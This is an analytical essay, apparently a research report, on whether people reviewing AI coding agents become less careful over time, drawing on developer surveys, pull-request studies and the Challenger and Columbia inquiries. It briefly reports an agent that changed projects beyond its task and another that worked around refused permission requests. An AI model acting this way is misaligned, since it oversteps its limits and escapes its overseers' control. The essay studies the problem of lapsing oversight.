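An approval rate is the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can have several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice before approving has a rate of 33%, which rises to 50% with only one comment before approval. The rise may therefore mean that reviewers accepted poor code sooner, or that agents needed fewer rounds of correction.

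### The comparison with human-written code

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient toward all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was lower for agents' code than for human-written code, at 30.7% compared with 37.8%. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 percentage points higher. The rate for agents' code reached 41.7% in July.

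General leniency cannot easily explain these opposite trends. But the comparison follows groups of reviewers month by month, rather than individuals. Of the 728 people who had reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 had reviewed enough of agents' code in both periods to show how the same people changed over time. The pull requests may also have changed. If developers increasingly gave routine work to agents and kept difficult work for themselves, approvals of human-written code would fall even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

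More importantly, we would expect a rise specific to agents if the agents were improving, and all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Reviewers may also have started out too suspicious. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in pull requests written by AI. Reviewers who start with too little trust should approve more often after seeing good work.

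Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time by fitting a statistical model to each person's reviews. Experience predicted approval, and the date added little. However, the two effects are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but their content may still have changed, since a change to refund logic can be as short as a change to a help page.

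The trend was also clearest for GitHub Copilot. Among people who had reviewed its code at least five times, approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all included zero. Cursor had only 18 such reviewers, so these results do not show that people react differently to different agents.

### Habituation, workload or better-informed trust

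Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code was better than they had assumed. They may have had too much to review and cleared the backlog by approving changes. Or they may have become habituated and approved by reflex. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload, but say they cannot rule out that reviewers' trust was justified.

In their main argument, Yu and colleagues point out that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They reason that a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

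That argument has two weaknesses. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say, so if agents made fewer mistakes, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. A reviewer who correctly believes that an agent has improved also has a reason to inspect its code less, so less inspection is not necessarily drift.

Waiting time runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes any time the request spent waiting for attention. The increase from 3.9 to 13.5 hours is consistent with a growing backlog, but it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between waiting time and approval, which is some evidence that backlog didn't lead to the approvals.

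Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which is needed to judge whether the extra approvals reflect drift. If code approved late in people's records caused more bugs than code approved early, that would be good evidence of drift. The extra approvals could be justified if the later code caused no more bugs and the possible harm was the same.

Comments are also a poor measure of attention. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. GitHub does not record how long developers look at code or how well they understand it.

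### Other studies of agents' pull requests

An approval rate also leaves out pull requests that nobody reviewed. If a reviewer stopped reviewing an agent's routine changes and merged them directly, those changes would no longer count toward her approval rate, which could even fall.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests as Yu and colleagues and found no recorded review for 61% of them. This sounds alarming, but a comparison within projects that also had human-written pull requests gives a different picture:

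| Recorded review, same projects | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By people and AI tools | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests written by agents and 31% of those written by people. But about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's work. Duma and colleagues therefore warn against treating review activity as a measure of human oversight. A fall in comments could mean that reviewers are giving an agent fewer instructions rather than examining its code less closely. The lack of a recorded review is ambiguous too, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

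*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found signs that human reviewers put more effort into agents' code. In conversations attached to specific lines, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds when an agent had written the code than when a person had. Some of the extra effort may go into working out what the code is for. Practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said their effort depended on whether a pull request came with a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who took responsibility for it.

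The result is a limited measure of how closely people review agents' code. Only 6,519 of the 278,790 conversations that Zhong and colleagues analyzed involved a person reviewing an agent's code. An agent's replies count toward the rounds, so an agent that answers readily can lengthen a conversation. The analysis also misses pull requests that reviewers approved without comment. The study compares agents' code with people's, so it does not show whether reviewers put in less effort as they gain experience.

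*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) appears to conflict most strongly with *Habituation at the Gate*. It traced pull requests in 2,860 projects and found that human review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

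Both findings can be true. Yu and colleagues measured how individuals responded once they reviewed something, mostly in the first half of 2025, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether projects reviewed agents' work at all, mostly after that. A project could start requiring a review for every pull request while its reviewers became quicker to approve. New projects also adopted agents during the period and may have been stricter from the start.

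Agarwal and colleagues stress that such results depend heavily on definitions. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had opened the request or assigned the work to the agent. If the agent counts as the author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common than it was for human-written code. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and independent review has declined sharply. The shop's developer is in the same position, since nobody else reads what she approves.

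The same study comes closest to showing risk tiers in ordinary use. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganized existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which of an agent's changes to review according to how risky they seem.

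The categories correspond only loosely to how critical a change is. A mistake in a test does no direct harm to customers, but it can let later errors through, which matters to anyone who relies on passing tests instead of reading code. The rates are totals for each kind of change over the whole period. Monthly rates for each project would show whether review increased for the changes that could do the most harm, and whether any project had moved a kind of change to a lower tier while its overall review rate improved.

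## What users say about their own habits

Logs record what users approved, but not which tasks they meant to check or why they stopped checking them, so researchers have to ask users directly. Most of the people they have asked are software developers, and most of those answered only once.

### Less care, but some firm limits

Salerno and colleagues asked most directly whether users had become more or less careful. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom had "stopped caring" about permission requests. They turned the recurring themes into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Only the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission were asked the questions about permissions.

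| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful with requests over time | 33.6% |
| They pay less attention after an agent has performed reliably several times | 31.8% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
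| They would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| They would never grant administrator rights | 56.1% |
| They would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

Thirty-six respondents said they had become less careful, and 34 said they pay less attention after an AI has repeatedly performed reliably. Salerno and colleagues do not report how many said both, so the share who described at least one of these changes could be between 34% and 65%.

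Some interviewees gave reasons for checking less that had nothing to do with the agent's record. One said there were too many requests to go through. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. A deadline leaves less time for review, which can justify skipping the review of a minor task, but it doesn't reduce the chance of an error or the harm it would cause.

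Salerno and colleagues think 33.6% is probably an underestimate, because people were describing their own behavior. But they recruited partly through online communities and professional contacts, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to answer, so the figure could be too high or too low. The published results also don't show which requests people had become less careful with, and someone who no longer reads requests to list the files in a folder is probably being sensible.

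### Whether the strictest tier holds

These answers suggest that people keep a few strict limits but check less of the work that falls below them. The answers cannot confirm this, because each person answered only once and the questions about limits did not cover how those limits had changed.

Someone who never grants administrator rights is also refusing to delegate a task, not reviewing one, so we can't infer much from her refusal about how she treats the critical tasks she does delegate, such as the online shop's database migrations. The closest evidence is the 76.6% who say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But a user who read every request in January, and by June only glances at deletions and ignores the rest, could still truthfully say that she checks deletions more carefully, even though she reviews them less closely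 than before.

A limit can also fail without the user relaxing it. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but an agent can expose passwords just by reading the file that contains them. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limits.

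Wu and colleagues asked about behavior instead of intentions. In August and September 2026, 203 developers reported how often they had approved seven kinds of action without close review in the past month, or in their last typical month. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, so developers do seem to be stricter about sensitive files.

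This is compatible with the limits in the other survey, where about 38% of respondents did not rule out access to sensitive data. If the careless approvals come from people like them, those users have not relaxed their strictest tier, because they never had one.

Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved permission requests without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve requests this way, with 70% often approving at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

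The second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use does not fully explain it. Candor might explain some of it, since people who readily report problems with agents may also readily report their own lapses.

The same developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Each developer may still treat activities differently, because the remaining 70% includes individual patterns as well as measurement error. Averages would hide these patterns if, for example, one developer gave agents little autonomy in testing and another gave them little in documentation.

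Developers who inspected diffs (displays of the exact lines changed) were less likely to approve four kinds of requested action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production databases. They may simply be more careful people, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps by giving the developer something concrete to check.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August of that year and interviewed 53 of them about their use of Claude. Many said they started by using Claude for simple tasks and moved on to complex ones.

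One engineer compared learning to rely on Claude to learning to rely on Google Maps. They first used the app only for unfamiliar routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and eventually for their daily commute, taking any detour it suggested. Similarly, they first asked Claude for database queries in SQL, which they didn't know, but not for code in Python, which they knew.

The comparison fairly describes how people learn that a tool is reliable, but it leaves out how serious an error can be. A wrong turn usually delays the driver by a few minutes, and the driver finds out by arriving late, whereas a faulty database query can go unnoticed. The engineer also began with the work they were least able to check, so some of the early successes may have been unnoticed errors.

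Anthropic staff usually kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowledge of the organization. Many called this boundary a "moving target" that they adjusted as models improved. That is consistent with Anthropic's internal logs, in which design and planning grew from 1.0% to 9.9% of employees' Claude Code tasks between February and August 2025.

A better model gives people good reason to delegate tasks they kept because the model did them badly, but less reason to delegate tasks they kept because an error would be disastrous. The staff's criteria mixed reliability with the seriousness of an error. The staff delegated work that was easy to verify, work where quality mattered little, and work that bored them. One person was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was, which is unrelated to either reliability or the seriousness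 of an error.

More than half of respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The lowest answer available was 0–20%, so someone who could delegate nothing would have given the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth. Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others took it to mean light checking.

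The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes the product. They might have exaggerated how much they could delegate, but most chose the lowest band, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result. Wanting to appear careful to their employer might explain it. Anthropic also interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

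Anthropic's later figures measure what users think AI can do, not how they review its work. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of its users in April, and The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports answers from about 9,700 of them. About 33% thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought it could handle 60 to 90%, and 4% thought it could do their entire job. About half of users therefore put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. A user may also believe that AI can handle a task and still check every result.

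Better evidence shows that Anthropic's staff now have more to review. Kwa (2026), writing at the AI evaluation organization METR, cites the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose an engineer used to review 80 of every 100 lines. If her output grew eightfold and her reviewing time and speed stayed the same, she would now review 10 of every 100. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This suggests that staff still review a good deal of code, but the bottleneck also puts pressure on them to review less.

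People who have used AI also want to delegate more to it outside software. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults, who each rated nine imagined uses of an AI agent in areas such as travel, personal finance and mental health. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Experience may have made them more willing to delegate, or they may have tried AI because they were already willing. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say, but their answers do not show how carefully they would check the agent's work before approving it.

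### How Simon Willison stopped reading every line

Simon Willison has publicly described his own reviewing habits since 2025. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) recalls that he at first drew a firm line between responsible use of AI and "vibe coding", which meant making software without looking at the code. He published a post on the distinction soon after the term appeared. He considered vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs would hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software meant for other people. His rule was therefore based on criticality, which he judged by who would be harmed by an error.

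On October 11, 2025, Willison wrote that he was beginning to suspect that a key skill in working with coding agents was an intuition for when their code did not need close review. He found the idea "deeply uncomfortable".

By May 6, 2026, he no longer reviewed every line of code that agents wrote, even for production. His main reason was that he trusted Claude Code to do certain kinds of tasks correctly, such as building a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results in a standard format. He also had it add tests and documentation.

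Willison compared agents with other teams at a large company. An engineering manager whose team relies on another team's image-resizing service reads the documentation, uses the service, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. He had started to treat agents the same way.

His first reason is partly sound, since he had seen many straightforward tasks done well and limited his confidence to those. But a simple endpoint can still be critical. It might return the correct customer records to someone who isn't authorized to see them, and tests that check only the results would pass.

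The comparison with another team is weaker because that team's engineers have presumably examined their own service, and other teams may have used it for months, while an agent's new code may never have been read or used by anyone. Waiting for trouble before looking at the code also misses errors that cause no visible trouble.

Willison raised some of these doubts too. He wrote that Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no professional reputation to lose. He felt guilty about using unreviewed code in production and saw an element of normalization of deviance in his behavior, because each unmonitored success might lead him to trust the agent at the wrong moment later.

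He also could no longer treat thorough tests and good documentation as signs that software was made with care, because an agent can produce both in half an hour. He now gave more weight to whether someone had used the software, ideally every day for a couple of weeks. Use can reveal errors that tests miss, although two weeks may be too short to reveal a rare one.

This is one person's account, and it includes no count of how much code he read at each date. But he wrote the October 2025 note at the time, so that part of the sequence does not depend on memory. The account also shows a user changing a rule for critical work even though he already knew that successes can breed overconfidence.

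### People who say they still check

Other developers say they have kept checking or even check more. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. The engineers rated whether using an AI assistant meant spending more or less time on six kinds of work.

Among the 88 respondents whose answers Vella and Blincoe could compare, 40% moved toward spending more time reviewing code and 23% toward spending less. The average change in reviewing was not statistically significant, but the overall balance of work shifted significantly from creating software (designing, writing and reorganizing code) toward verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging).

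A shift toward verification counts against the idea that everyone gradually stops checking, but it can happen because people write less code themselves. Time spent reviewing also doesn't show how closely they review each change. If an assistant doubled the amount of code and the engineer spent 20% more time reviewing, each line would get 40% less review time.

The engineers' comments differed on whether they were checking more or less than before. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier and fact-checking much more. Another was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable.

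The study also predates most current agents. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the most common tools. Between the questionnaires, 82% of the engineers changed their combination of tools, so a change in checking could reflect a change in tools. Forty percent of the original participants did not complete both questionnaires, and Vella and Blincoe suspect that disappointed users were more likely to drop out. If disappointed users also check more, the results would understate how common checking was.

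For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The participants decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not judge the answer. Her approach is the opposite of the Google Maps progression, which began with an unfamiliar language.

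The developers commonly gave AI page layouts, simple data operations and automated tests, and kept architecture and business rules for themselves. But one developer on a financial project let AI write a business rule he did not fully understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse operations.

Users don't always check the results they are able to check. One junior developer reserved closer review for complex work and at first accepted simple tasks, such as a sum, without checking them, though he tested them later. But a task's complexity is a poor guide to how much an error in it would matter. At the online shop, the refund logic might be a single subtraction, and an error in it would still send money to the wrong people.

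The interviews also give reason to doubt such accounts. Nearly all the participants agreed that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One said that AI takes away other people's critical thinking, but that he used it to learn. Any of them might have been right, but it would be surprising if nearly all were. Bastos and Ribeiro warn that people may describe their behavior as more rational than it is. They also interviewed each person only once, so they cannot show whether participants kept checking.

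### A tier the user has stopped applying

A user can report that she has become less careful only if she remembers how carefully she used to check and notices how carefully she checks now. Habituation makes the second part difficult. The developer at the online shop would probably say, and believe, that she reviews every database migration, even though she no longer does. Her rule still requires it, and she may remember the first script she read better than the last prompt she clicked through.

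Self-reports should be better at detecting deliberate changes than ones users didn't notice. Willison could describe his change because he had thought about it. A user who approves by reflex may not have noticed a change to report. If so, surveys would overstate how consistently users review tasks in the strictest tier, because the rule for that tier is the clearest and so the easiest to repeat.

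The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Some may look closely at only the file name or the command. Thirty-six people said they had become less careful with requests over time, but only 27 said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined. At least nine people therefore reported becoming less careful without reporting limited or declining attention.

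People can be wrong even about the direction of a change in their own work. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomized trial in which AI tools made developers take 19% longer on their tasks, but the developers estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%.

Users can also underestimate how carefully they review. An experienced user may feel careless when she has only become faster at reading scripts. Someone who feels guilty about skipping a few reviews may remember skipping many. Surveys of current users also leave out people who stopped using agents after a serious failure, and those people may have had the most to say about checking too little.

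Bastos and Ribeiro propose comparing what people say about their use of AI with what they do. To apply this to risk tiers, a researcher could ask a user which kinds of task she always reviews in full, then check several recent approvals of each kind to see whether she had opened the script and could explain what it did. If she named migrations but had opened none of the scripts and could not explain them, she would be describing a top tier that she did not apply in practice. Repeating the comparison every few months would show when her behavior began to differ from her description.

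## Accident inquiries and incident reports

The inquiries into two space shuttle accidents compared NASA's ratings of how critical the shuttle's parts were with what its managers decided before each launch. NASA had rated the parts before any of them failed and kept records of the decisions, so investigators could follow both over several years. None of the studies of AI users described so far could do this.

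### The joints in Challenger's booster rockets

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's stacked steel segments, with the second ring as a backup in case the first failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to reach the rings.

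In November 1980, NASA rated the joint 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew but that it had a backup. A 1977 test had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, and NASA acknowledged in the entry for that rating that it did not know whether the backup, a second ring, would still seal after the joint opened. After more tests, NASA changed the rating to 1 because it could no longer count on the backup.

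| Date | What happened | Rating of the joints between segments | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded an O-ring on the second flight | 1R | Did not consider it in the readiness reviews for the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA accepted that the second ring might not seal | Changed from 1R to 1 | Kept the design |
| March 1983 | The joint did not meet a rule requiring a backup | 1 | Waived the rule |
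| March 1984 | Gas had eroded O-rings again on the tenth flight | 1 | Accepted that some erosion might occur |
| July 1985 | Engineers had found that a first ring in another joint, at the nozzle, never sealed | 1 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| January 1986 | Staff marked the problem as closed | 1 | Launched Challenger without a waiver |

Only the December 1982 change altered the rating, making it stricter, while the later steps altered the response. The 1983 waiver had some support, since a Thiokol engineer had argued in writing that one ring was enough, citing tests and the record of the Titan rocket, which used a single ring. But managers also kept relying on the backup that the new rating had ruled out. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle program manager, testified that he had expected two working seals most of the time. In February 1985, reviewers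 at NASA headquarters accepted O-ring damage partly because of "redundancy".

Under NASA's rules, a launch constraint stayed in force until someone had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and had the authority to waive it. He described it as a duty to check before each launch that the latest damage was within earlier experience. Under that interpretation, the damage no longer had to stop, as long as it stayed within what had been seen before.

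In December 1985, Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution when the company asked NASA to close the problem in NASA's tracking system. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that staff had mistakenly marked the problem closed. As a result, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

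### How safe flights became evidence

After erosion returned in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Managers approved the next flight based on this margin of about 5%. In later reviews, they often dismissed erosion because it was within the range they had seen before.

In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches. Thiokol's calculated maximum was by then 0.070 inches, so the analysis behind the earlier approvals was wrong for that joint. NASA blamed an inadequate leak test, raised the test pressure and kept flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette because NASA treated each flight it got away with as a reason to lower its standards a little.

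The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one provided some evidence that the joint was safe, but far from enough for a part whose failure would kill the crew. Even if the flights had been independent trials of an unchanging system, they would only have made a failure rate above about 12% per flight implausible.

The system had also changed. From early 1984, NASA tested the joints between segments for leaks at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from gas. Gas damaged these joints on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change. The early flights were therefore a poor guide to the later ones, just as an agent's record may be a poor guide to how the next version of its model will perform.

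On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers discussed whether cold weather made O-ring damage more likely. They compared temperatures only for the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Across all flights, the joints between segments had damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The joint temperature for Challenger's last launch was 31°F. The undamaged flights were useful evidence, but only when compared with the damaged ones.

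### Foam strikes on Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's original requirements allowed essentially no debris from the critical area of the tank. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and after the first, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shielding tiles.

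Challenger's joint had kept its strict rating while the response to damage weakened. With foam, managers also changed the label. In 1983, a large piece broke off a foam ramp near where the tank attached to the shuttle. NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant it had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. It closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, but there is no record that it corrected the cause.

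By 1990, managers were describing foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992, NASA for the first time launched a mission before closing the anomaly from the previous one. Later that year, after the ramp lost foam again, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another decided the foam loss was not a safety issue. In 1993, NASA called further foam loss "in-family", its term for a problem it had already seen, analyzed and understood.

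These labels had written definitions, but managers applied them loosely. NASA was supposed to accept a risk only if the circumstances behind it were unlikely to recur. Yet of the 79 missions with available photographs, 65 showed foam loss.

In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit a booster and tore its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording another anomaly. Managers declined, the first time they had done so for a known loss of foam from the ramp. They asked for an explanation and a remedy instead, but the deadline slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's final flight.

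At the readiness review before the first of the two launches, a presenter argued that foam had not endangered the shuttle in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have lost foam. Most of those flights provide little evidence about what a large piece of foam could do. By the presenter's own count, only three were relevant, the same number of trials as the online shop's developer had with database migrations, so a high failure rate was still plausible. The board later examined old images and found two more ramp losses that NASA had missed.

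NASA also had a warning about how much damage debris could do. In 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, exposing the skin beneath to the heat of reentry. A thick aluminum plate happened to be at that spot, and the mission's commander told the board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera during that flight, but when foam hit Columbia, managers declined to have the crew look. As in the near-miss experiments, a lucky escape seems to have left little lasting concern.

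### Normalization of deviance and the problem of hindsight

The Columbia board described the history of foam strikes as normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term for a group's growing acceptance of departures from its own standards. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, emphasizes that the idea of what is normal shifts in small steps. In both shuttle cases, a flight returned with damage that the design was meant to prevent. Engineers analyzed the damage, managers accepted it, and at the next review they compared new damage with the damage already accepted instead of with the original standard.

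Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she attributes the mistake to NASA's "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". A summary of the book on the website Psych Safety says she found that NASA broke no rules. That is hard to reconcile with the Presidential Commission's finding that NASA required staff to report launch constraints to more senior managers, and that nobody reported the constraint on this launch. Still, managers relaxed the safety standard mostly through official reviews and waivers, the same procedures meant to enforce it.

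Hindsight makes the drift look more obvious than it may have been at the time. Inquiries study accidents, so accepted departures that never cause harm attract little attention. In 1984, for example, George Morefield, an engineer at another booster company, told NASA that gas routinely reached the O-rings in the Titan rocket's test motors, although their designers had meant to prevent this. Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. If one had failed, an investigator could have told much the same story about Titan as about Challenger.

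Vaughan's defenders can reply that the drift at NASA was visible before the accidents. NASA engineers had called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in 1979. In tests reported in June 1985, an O-ring at 50°F had not sprung back into contact after ten minutes. The next month, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company that the joint could fail and kill the crew. Morefield himself thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than Titan's. Vaughan also worked from documents written at the time, which reduces the influence of hindsight, though she knew which documents would turn out to matter.

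This reply is convincing for the later decisions about the O-rings, because by the summer of 1985 the managers' reasons for flying conflicted with their own rating and with the latest measurements. It is less convincing for March 1984, when a calculation and a test supported the managers, though with a thin margin. The reply also cannot show how often normalization of deviance leads to an accident, which would require counting the departures that organizations accepted without harm.

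The Columbia accident is not a fully independent test of Vaughan's theory. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the Columbia inquiry recruited her, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of one chapter of its report. The board's interpretation of how NASA labeled foam strikes therefore depends partly on her theory, although the record of those labels does not.

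### Two warnings about AI

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argued in December 2025 that the AI industry is repeating the pattern (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). He says companies treat language model output as reliable even though it is unpredictable and an attacker can sometimes control it. They let systems take consequential actions based on that output, usually without trouble, and gradually reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

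Rehberger's last point is his strongest, since thousands of uneventful sessions may include no attacks, much as most of the 112 shuttle flights included no known foam loss from the ramp. The comparison with NASA is looser in other respects. An AI company may have no written standards like NASA's to depart from, and an uneventful session leaves no physical damage to measure, such as the eroded rings NASA found after shuttle flights. Rehberger's quoted claims also don't include measurements of how any company's oversight changed over time.

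Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, made a similar argument in June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he used the example of an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects the same of people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions. They do a good job at first, then "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

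Brandwine gives no figures, though Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is consistent with his account. His example differs from the shuttle cases because nothing is wrong when an alarm is false, so responding less eagerly can be partly justified, whereas an eroded O-ring meant that something was wrong even when the shuttle landed safely. A permission prompt for a harmless command is closer to the false alarm, while an agent's mistake that happens to do no harm is closer to the eroded O-ring.

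Brandwine says Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", meaning that the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. Amazon also uses software to limit what its agents can do. Responsibility may make people more careful about which tasks they delegate, but it isn't a way to detect errors. Mulloy, who told the commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness to launch, waived the constraint six times.

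### An organization's drift and one user's

Rehberger describes what companies come to accept, while Brandwine mostly describes what happens to one person's attention. The two can occur separately. A nurse who misses an alarm may still believe that every alarm needs a response, and a company can lower its standard while each employee follows the new one carefully.

Organizations can also drift because information gets lost between levels of management, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". In February 1985, NASA's booster managers had an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached headquarters, it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. A developer who works alone has no such layers, so if she overlooks a warning, she more likely misjudged the risk, was busy, or approved out of habit.

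The online shop's developer also lacks some of NASA's protections. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol objected in writing for years, and investigators later used their memos to reconstruct the drift. She has no colleague to object and no dated record of her reasons.

Her database migrations resemble Challenger's joint, because the strict rule is still in place and only her response has weakened. Her refund logic is more like Columbia's foam, because she lowered the tier itself after nothing went wrong. Someone reading her rules would see neither change, because the migration rule is the same and she never wrote down a tier for the refund logic. Willison, who saw an element of normalization of deviance in his own reviewing, also applied to one person a term that Vaughan developed for organizations.

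One user's habits can become an organization's standard. Suppose the shop hires a second developer, who copies the first one's settings, including the rule that allows any Python program to run. The second developer never reviewed those programs, so he has not become less careful. But neither developer now checks them, and only the first could remember a time when anyone did.

Organizations can also tighten their rules. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after outages that cost it orders and revenue. Internal documents had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that it happened because an engineer followed an agent's bad advice. The added reviews don't necessarily contradict Brandwine, since a senior engineer examining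 a finished change has a different job from a user approving hundreds of single actions. But the outages were impossible to overlook, whereas O-ring erosion did NASA little harm until it destroyed a shuttle.

### What 290 reports of damaged files can show

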